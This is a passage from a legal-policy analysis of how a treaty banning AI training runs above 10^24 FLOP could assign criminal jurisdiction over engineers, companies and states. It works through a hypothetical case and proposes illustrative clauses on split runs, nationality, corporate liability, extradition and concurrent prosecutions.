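| State and defendant | Convention against Corruption | Budapest Convention | Convention against Torture | Chemical Weapons Convention |
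|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the engineer | Need not | Need not | Need not, unless the engineer comes to A | Need not |
| B, the engineer | May; must if it refuses extradition because of nationality | Unclear | Must | Must |
| C, the engineer | Must, if directing a run is part of the offence | Must, on the same condition | Must | Must |
| A, the company | Unclear | Unclear | May | May |

B's position under the Budapest Convention is unclear because the run must also be a crime where it took place. The engineer typed the commands in C, where the run is a crime, but the chips were in N, where it is legal, and the convention does not specify which place counts.

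The company is the least exposed to punishment, because none of the four treaties clearly obliges A to be able to punish it. The torture convention has no article on companies, and the chemical weapons clause on conduct abroad covers only natural persons. The other two treaties require parties to make companies liable but do not mention acts abroad. B has no link to the company, and C's only link is an engineer who works for the company's subsidiary.

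The engineer was exposed to prosecution mainly because they worked from C. If they had flown to N instead, C would have had no territorial jurisdiction, and B's duty under the Budapest model would clearly have lapsed too. Only the torture and chemical weapons models would still have required B to be able to prosecute.

### Three changes to the facts

Suppose the company splits the run across three sites, each performing 10^24 FLOP. The ban covers only runs above that figure, so if each site counts separately, nobody has broken it. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a "computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Their definition doesn't mention the building or the owner of the chips, so three sites that train one model together are probably one run. If the sites work one after another, the later stages may count as post-training (further training of an existing model),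 for which the limit is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. But the draft has no rule for adding up successive rounds of post-training, so ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP might each be lawful.

Next, suppose the engineer gives up B's nationality and takes N's. If this happens after the run, the Budapest wording still covers the engineer as a former national, but the torture convention's "is a national" may not. If it happens before the run, B has no nationality link under any of the four models.

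Finally, suppose A, B and C all open cases. A investigates the company and wants to charge the engineer as an accomplice, while B and C each want to try the engineer. Only the corruption and cybercrime models call for the three states to consult, and none of the four models ranks the states' claims or rules out a second trial.

### The prohibited acts and split runs

Scher and colleagues propose the thresholds and several of the definitions used here, but they do not propose a jurisdiction clause that would resolve this case. The illustrative numbered paragraphs below adapt rules from treaties on other subjects, and the argument for each is inferred from how those treaties have worked.

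> 1. Each party shall make it a crime to knowingly carry out, direct or finance a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP.
> 2. Computation counts towards the same run if it shapes the parameters of one model, or of several models that a developer plans to combine, regardless of who performs it or where.

Paragraph 2 borrows from money-laundering law. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a payment to stay below that figure is a crime. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with dividing a training run among cloud providers to keep each part under a reporting threshold.

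The largest group of chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If splitting the work did not reduce efficiency, six such groups, together worth about $3 million at 2025 prices, could finish the company's run in that time. The draft agreement forbids networking small clusters in this way, but that rule governs where chips may be. Paragraph 2 would make whoever organised the run criminally liable for its total compute.

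Proving the total is harder. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), investigators might recognise a split run from the data passing between sites, but would struggle unless cloud providers shared information. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen that interval to disguise the pattern. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or giving the job of detection to intelligence agencies. The aggregation rule would at least give the police a reason to question the people involved.

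The rule also burdens innocent developers, because anyone who builds on a published model would need to know how much computation went into it. Developers would therefore have to release a running total with each model. The word "knowingly" protects a student whose small addition unexpectedly takes a model over the limit. Models that already exceeded 10^24 FLOP when the treaty took effect would need a separate allowance. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training would work if it applied to all later rounds combined.

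People need to know in advance what is criminal, and a computation threshold is better for that purpose than a definition based on what a system can do, because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Sanders and Casar use a capability-based definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their American bill from September 2026, which would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Critics can object that the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a level that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, so legislators might have to keep lowering the threshold.

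Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. A regulator can apply a lowered threshold to licences at once, but a criminal court should apply it only to training runs that begin after the change is published. Otherwise, it would punish people for acts that were legal when they started.

The draft agreement also assumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. That may be a sensible rule between governments, but in a criminal trial it would conflict with the presumption of innocence. Paragraph 1 avoids this conflict by requiring prosecutors to prove only that the defendant knew the size of the run.

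### Where a distributed run takes place

> 3. A run takes place in every state where chips perform part of it and in every state from which a person directs it.

This paragraph would settle that C has jurisdiction, because the engineer directed the run from C. It would also give each party that hosts one of the three sites territorial jurisdiction over the whole run. It extends the understanding in the Convention against Corruption that an offence may take place in a territory "in whole or in part". Scher and colleagues' rule on work split between countries covers only research.

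Giving jurisdiction to every state that hosts part of a training run would increase concurrent jurisdiction, since a run on fifty sites could give as many as fifty states a claim. It could also expose volunteers to criminal investigation. By 2025, startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and some decentralised projects let people contribute their own computers. Someone who lends a graphics card to such a project should not risk prison in every country involved. Negotiators could exempt anyone who supplies less than, say, 1% of the computation and does not direct or finance the run.

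A more basic objection is that location may soon stop mattering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the scholar Milton Mueller's view that AI computation is "just distributed computing", which governments could regulate only by controlling distributed computing as a whole. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and accepts that, if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. It adds that peer-to-peer training has no single point of control that a regulator could switch off.

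Decentralised training is a serious problem for any treaty that relies on finding data centres, but less of a problem for a clause about people. A decentralised run still needs somebody to write the training code, choose the data and recruit the participants. If the chips become harder to find, jurisdiction over those organisers becomes more useful, although proving what they did also becomes harder.

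### Nationals and residents

> 4. Each party shall establish jurisdiction over a person who was its national, or habitually lived in its territory, when the offence took place, whether or not the state where it took place punishes the act.
> 5. Each party shall also establish jurisdiction over a person who has since become its national, if the act was already a crime under a law that applied to that person.

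Paragraph 4 combines the strict duty in the torture and chemical weapons treaties with the Lanzarote Convention's rule on residents. B could try the engineer even if all the work took place in N, and renouncing B's nationality afterwards would not remove B's jurisdiction. B would also have jurisdiction if the engineer were a citizen of N who lived in B and went home for three weeks to direct the run.

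Paragraph 5 is deliberately narrower. A citizen of N who took part in a legal run there and moved to B years later broke no law that applied to them. Without some form of dual criminality, a rule on new nationals would punish such people retroactively.

National bills suggest that governments may not cover conduct abroad unless a treaty requires it. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or circumvent their ban. Their summary does not mention Americans' conduct abroad, and relies on international agreements, work with allies and export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. If the bill's text has the same omission, it might not cover that conduct, because American courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. In Britain, the first purpose of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence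 Security Bill* is to prevent the development of superintelligence "within the United Kingdom". Out-Law News reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private members' bill, a type that very rarely becomes law.

The duty would be hard to negotiate, since Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States did not fully accept even the milder duty in the Budapest Convention. A treaty could allow reservations on jurisdiction over residents, but if it allowed them on jurisdiction over nationals, the states with the most AI engineers might be the first to use them.

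N's government would also object that it has made a considered choice. The Lanzarote Convention could drop dual criminality partly because some host states lacked the laws or resources to protect children. N, by contrast, may have studied AI training carefully and decided it wants the industry. There is also no worldwide agreement about large training runs comparable to the agreement about torture.

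The strength of the reply depends on the danger. If a run in N could kill people everywhere, as Scher and colleagues believe, N's choice affects far more than its own territory, and B has good reason to forbid its nationals to help. If the danger is mostly that N's citizens lose jobs or privacy, N is entitled to take that risk, and B should respect its decision. So the duty should cover only the gravest act, a knowing breach of the upper threshold. Even then, B would punish its own nationals and claim no power over N's.

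### Companies and foreign subsidiaries

> 6. Each party shall be able to punish a company organised under its law, or managed from its territory, if anyone commits the offence anywhere for the company's benefit.
> 7. The same applies to a parent company if a company it controls commits the offence, unless the parent took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

The "benefit" rule comes from the EU's terrorism directive, and "all reasonable steps" comes from the American rule on investments in Chinese AI. Together they would close the largest gap in the invented case, because State A could punish the company whatever the nationality of the engineer or the directors, and wherever the board met. State A would not need to claim jurisdiction over the subsidiary, which State N may regard as a local company.

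The clause should not make a company's liability depend on first convicting an individual. Software may eventually manage most of a training run, which might leave no lead engineer to charge. But someone will still have decided to pay for the chips, and the company will still benefit.

Compliance would be expensive, since a parent with subsidiaries in twenty countries would have to monitor how each one uses its chips. N might also forbid the subsidiary to send its records abroad. The parent could then have to choose between breaking N's law and failing to take reasonable steps under A's. A fair court would ask whether the parent could have cut off funding, staff or access to its models, since it wouldn't need the subsidiary's records to do so.

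Companies could reorganise to avoid the rule. The parent might sell 51% of the subsidiary to a friendly investor, or license its training code to an independent firm in N. Negotiators can define control to include contracts, loans and the supply of essential technology. But they can do little if the whole company moves to N, with its managers and shareholders. The rule would then no longer give A jurisdiction over the company, and the treaty would depend on chip controls and the nationalities of the staff.

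Heavy penalties do not solve this. Sanders and Casar want a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break their ban, which presumably means dissolving them. If A dissolved the parent, the subsidiary in N and the model would still exist. A could try to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary, but N's courts would decide whether to recognise the seizure. A fine the parent can pay, together with an order to shut down the project and delete the model, might achieve more.

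### Suspects in third countries

> 8. A party shall extradite any suspect in its territory over whom another party must have jurisdiction, or submit the case to its own prosecutors, whether or not anyone has requested extradition.

Suppose the engineer finishes the run, stays in N for a year and then goes on holiday to state E, another party. B's government, which owns part of the company, never asks for extradition. Under the corruption and cybercrime models, E has no duty to act. Paragraph 8 follows the Hague formula from the 1970 hijacking convention, so E would have to arrange extradition or consider prosecuting the engineer itself. E would also need a statute giving its courts jurisdiction over such suspects.

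E's prosecutors might know little about AI, and they might have no evidence because the chips are in N and the company is in A. Few offences depend so heavily on technical records. The treaty's technical body could help by supplying experts and any monitoring data it holds. Prosecutors could still drop a weak case.

The paragraph is narrower than the Hague formula in that it applies only if some party already has a link to the suspect through territory, nationality or residence. A lifelong citizen of N who worked only in N could change planes in E without fear of arrest. This leaves a gap, but the broader rule would be hard to defend for conduct that many governments still consider legitimate business.

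### Licences for smaller runs

> 9. A company organised under a party's law, and any company under its control, shall hold a licence from that party before carrying out a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in a state that has not joined. The party may grant the licence only if inspectors can check the run on site.

A training run of 10^22 FLOP takes 16 H100s about a week. Imprisoning people for a run of that size would be excessive, but a ban on large runs is hard to enforce if nobody checks the medium-sized ones. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, developers seeking the inspectors' approval for a run in this range would have to submit their code, their data and an estimate of the computing involved, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Paragraph 9 extends that supervision to subsidiaries in non-party states, much as American launch law requires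 citizens to get approval for rockets they launch abroad.

N could refuse to admit the inspectors, but then no company from A could lawfully do this work there. N would lose some investment, while its own firms would carry on. N's government would probably call the rule coercive, and the rule does put pressure on N to join. The companies are better placed than N because they can apply to do the same run in a state that has joined.

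Individuals would not need a licence. Otherwise a citizen of B who took a university job in N would need B's permission to train a fairly small model, and B would have to process applications from all its researchers abroad. The treaty could also keep the exceptions that Scher and colleagues suggest for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A company that operated without a licence would pay an administrative fine, and the criminal offence would still cover only training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

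### When A, B and C all open cases

> 10. A party that opens a case shall notify every other party with jurisdiction within 7 days. Each party shall answer a request to consult within 10 days.
> 11. If the parties do not agree within 60 days, the state where an individual acted has the first right to try that person, and the state where a company is organised has the first right to proceed against it. If that state has neither brought charges nor given written reasons within six months, another may proceed.
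> 12. The other parties shall share their evidence with the state that takes the case, which shall have jurisdiction over the whole run.
> 13. A final acquittal bars a second trial for the same run in any party, as does a conviction if the person has served or is serving the sentence. Neither bars a second trial if the first was a sham.

Existing treaties and EU law supply most of these rules. For disputes between governments, Scher and colleagues propose an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within 5 days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Prosecutors need more time than diplomats to read a file, but they should not have years. While prosecutors confer, any party able to stop a continuing run should be free to do so.

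In the hypothetical case, C would try the engineer and A would proceed against the company. B would have to wait, but if C did nothing for six months, B could act without proving that C was unwilling. Paragraph 11 reduces the problems a fixed ranking would have caused in the Airbus case, because it applies only after talks fail and treats people and companies separately. But if several engineers worked in different countries, the paragraph would spread their trials across several countries, which would give prosecutors good reason to agree on a better arrangement before the deadline.

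Sharing evidence creates a risk that does not arise in bribery cases. The file might contain training code, or even the parameters of a dangerous model, and sending copies to three governments could spread the technology the treaty is meant to contain. Prosecutors mostly need to prove how much computation took place and who ordered it, and chip records, invoices and messages may be enough for that. The technical body could examine the code on site and certify the total amount of computation to the court, subject to questions from the defence.

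The rule against double prosecution could let state A block prosecutions by the other states by accepting a small fine from its national champion. For companies, it may be better to let other states proceed but require them to deduct what the company has already paid from any new fine, as American prosecutors did with Airbus. For individuals, a complete bar is fairer. The aggregation rule strengthens that bar because it counts the three sites as one run, so no state could try the engineer separately for each site.

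### Reports on enactment

> 14. Each party shall report every year which law implements each paragraph, how many reports of conduct abroad it received, and what it did about them.

Almost three decades after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, about a third of its parties had not fully extended their penal law to nationals abroad. An AI treaty might need such laws much sooner. Scher and colleagues give governments 120 days to move chip clusters into declared facilities, and few legislatures pass a criminal statute so quickly. Companies could therefore face strict rules at home for months or years before any law applied to their work abroad.

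A treaty could speed this up by linking enactment to trade. Under Scher and colleagues' Article VI, sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval. After a grace period, negotiators could limit that presumption to states that have passed the required laws. The OPCW's experience suggests that poorer states would first need a model statute and funded help with drafting.

Governments might still exaggerate, so reviewers from other parties could check the statutes, as they do under the Convention against Corruption. Prosecutors would object to revealing open investigations, but the figures could be published after a year's delay and without names.

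### Projects that governments run

The clause would be weakest against a government that broke the ban itself. If A's defence ministry conducted a secret run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, A's prosecutors would be unlikely to charge the people who ordered it. Other states could try to prosecute them, but officials generally have immunity in foreign courts for official acts.

The International Law Commission's 1996 draft code of international crimes left aggression out of the duty to extradite or prosecute. The Commission reasoned that a national court ruling on another state's aggression would violate the principle that equals have no authority over one another, and could endanger peace. A court in one state that tried another state's officials for a military AI project would cause much the same problems.

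The comparison is inexact because the court would have to decide only whether particular people knowingly exceeded a numerical limit, not whether A had started a war. The torture convention also defines torture as involving public officials. In 1999 Britain's highest court held that Augusto Pinochet had no immunity from extradition for torture committed after Britain, Chile and Spain had all joined that treaty. Negotiators could provide that an official position is no defence and that immunity ends when a person leaves office. Such terms might worry a mid-career engineer, but a minister with no plans to travel could probably ignore them.

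Preventing the run would depend mostly on the treaty's other rules. Scher and colleagues' agreement bans the state itself from carrying out the run and provides for inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But each inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. Military facilities may also get lighter physical inspection. Where inspections are blocked or limited, detection would depend on foreign intelligence and informants. The clause could help informants by exempting anyone who reports a run in good faith from prosecution for having worked on it.

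### Nationals of N working in N

If N's own citizens carry out the run in N for a local company, no party has a link based on territory, nationality or residence. N is not in breach, because it has not joined the treaty. The draft clause does not cover these people, even though their model could be just as dangerous.

Parties could claim universal jurisdiction over them. The Hague formula already lets a state try a foreign hijacker for a foreign hijacking, and someone who believed that a single run might end human life would see a stronger case here. But international law usually bases universal jurisdiction on broad agreement about the gravity of a crime. If only some states had joined the treaty, N could object that the parties were imposing their own policy on its citizens, and it might arrest their engineers in return.

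Scher and colleagues do not propose such prosecutions either. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, their Article I requires parties only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to prevent development in states that have not signed. It does not oblige parties to enforce the ban on those states.

Jurisdiction over nationals still affects N indirectly. Working there becomes riskier for engineers and companies from member states, so N would have to rely more on its own. How much that slows N down depends on how many skilled people it has. The clause would slow N very little if N were China, and much more if N were a small state that had to recruit most of its staff abroad.

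### Research and speech

Scher and colleagues would restrict training runs and also research that makes AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including teaching or publishing that research. If the clause on nationals covered these research restrictions, B could prosecute a citizen for publishing a paper in N, even if publishing it was legal there.

The American precedents for restricting technical information are uncomfortable. American law automatically classifies some information about nuclear weapons as secret, even if a private person works it out. Scher and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether this is constitutional. The question arose in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb and then dropped the case. Until 1996 the United States also used its arms-export rules to restrict the spread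 of encryption methods, which now protect ordinary online payments.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law requires states to regulate AI that threatens human survival, and that this duty gives them a legal justification if their restrictions are challenged. The argument has some force for the ban on large runs, because a state that must protect life must presumably be able to stop an activity it reasonably considers lethal. But the duty does not justify every restriction. Limits on speech must still be clear and no wider than necessary, and the boundary of "restricted research" would be unclear and subject to change, since the technical body could redraw it overnight in an emergency.

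It therefore seems better to limit the clause to running, directing and financing computation. The drawback is that a researcher in N could still publish a method that makes training three times cheaper, which would undermine the threshold as much as a year of ordinary progress. Parties that want to cover research abroad could do so under their own laws, and the treaty could require them to apply dual criminality when they do. Engineers would not escape liability by calling a run an experiment, because the offence depends on the run's size, whatever its purpose.

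### Use against exiles

An AI treaty would give authoritarian governments a new reason to ask for people's arrest. Suppose the engineer left B after criticising its president. B then accuses the engineer of directing a banned run in N and asks E to arrest them. The run may never have taken place, but a judge in E might struggle to tell that from a file full of technical claims.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse their agreement, since it involves monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. But they argue that unrestricted development carries a much greater risk of tyranny, because one person or company might control a superintelligence. Even if they are right about the world as a whole, their argument does not help the engineer in E's custody.

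The narrow offence in paragraph 1 leaves less room for abuse than the loosely defined crimes that Scher-Zagier criticises in the UN cybercrime treaty, because B would have to prove a number. The draft clause also gives states no jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality. If it did, a government could claim jurisdiction by alleging that a foreign model had harmed its citizens. Scher-Zagier recommends abolishing that basis or limiting it, for instance to violent offences that every state condemns.

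The treaty could require the technical body to confirm, before E surrendered anyone, that a run above the threshold probably took place. The body would have to rely on chip records or other evidence of its own, a check that few suppression conventions can offer. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, which could protect a guilty engineer but could not create a false finding. The check would also sometimes fail because the body may have no records from N. E would then have to refuse extradition and rely on its own inquiry.

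B might use a run that really took place as a pretext, ignoring ten loyal engineers and pursuing the one who criticised the president. E should be able to refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to expect persecution, as the Convention against Corruption allows. Under paragraph 8, E would then submit the case to its own prosecutors, so the engineer would answer for the run in a court that B does not control.
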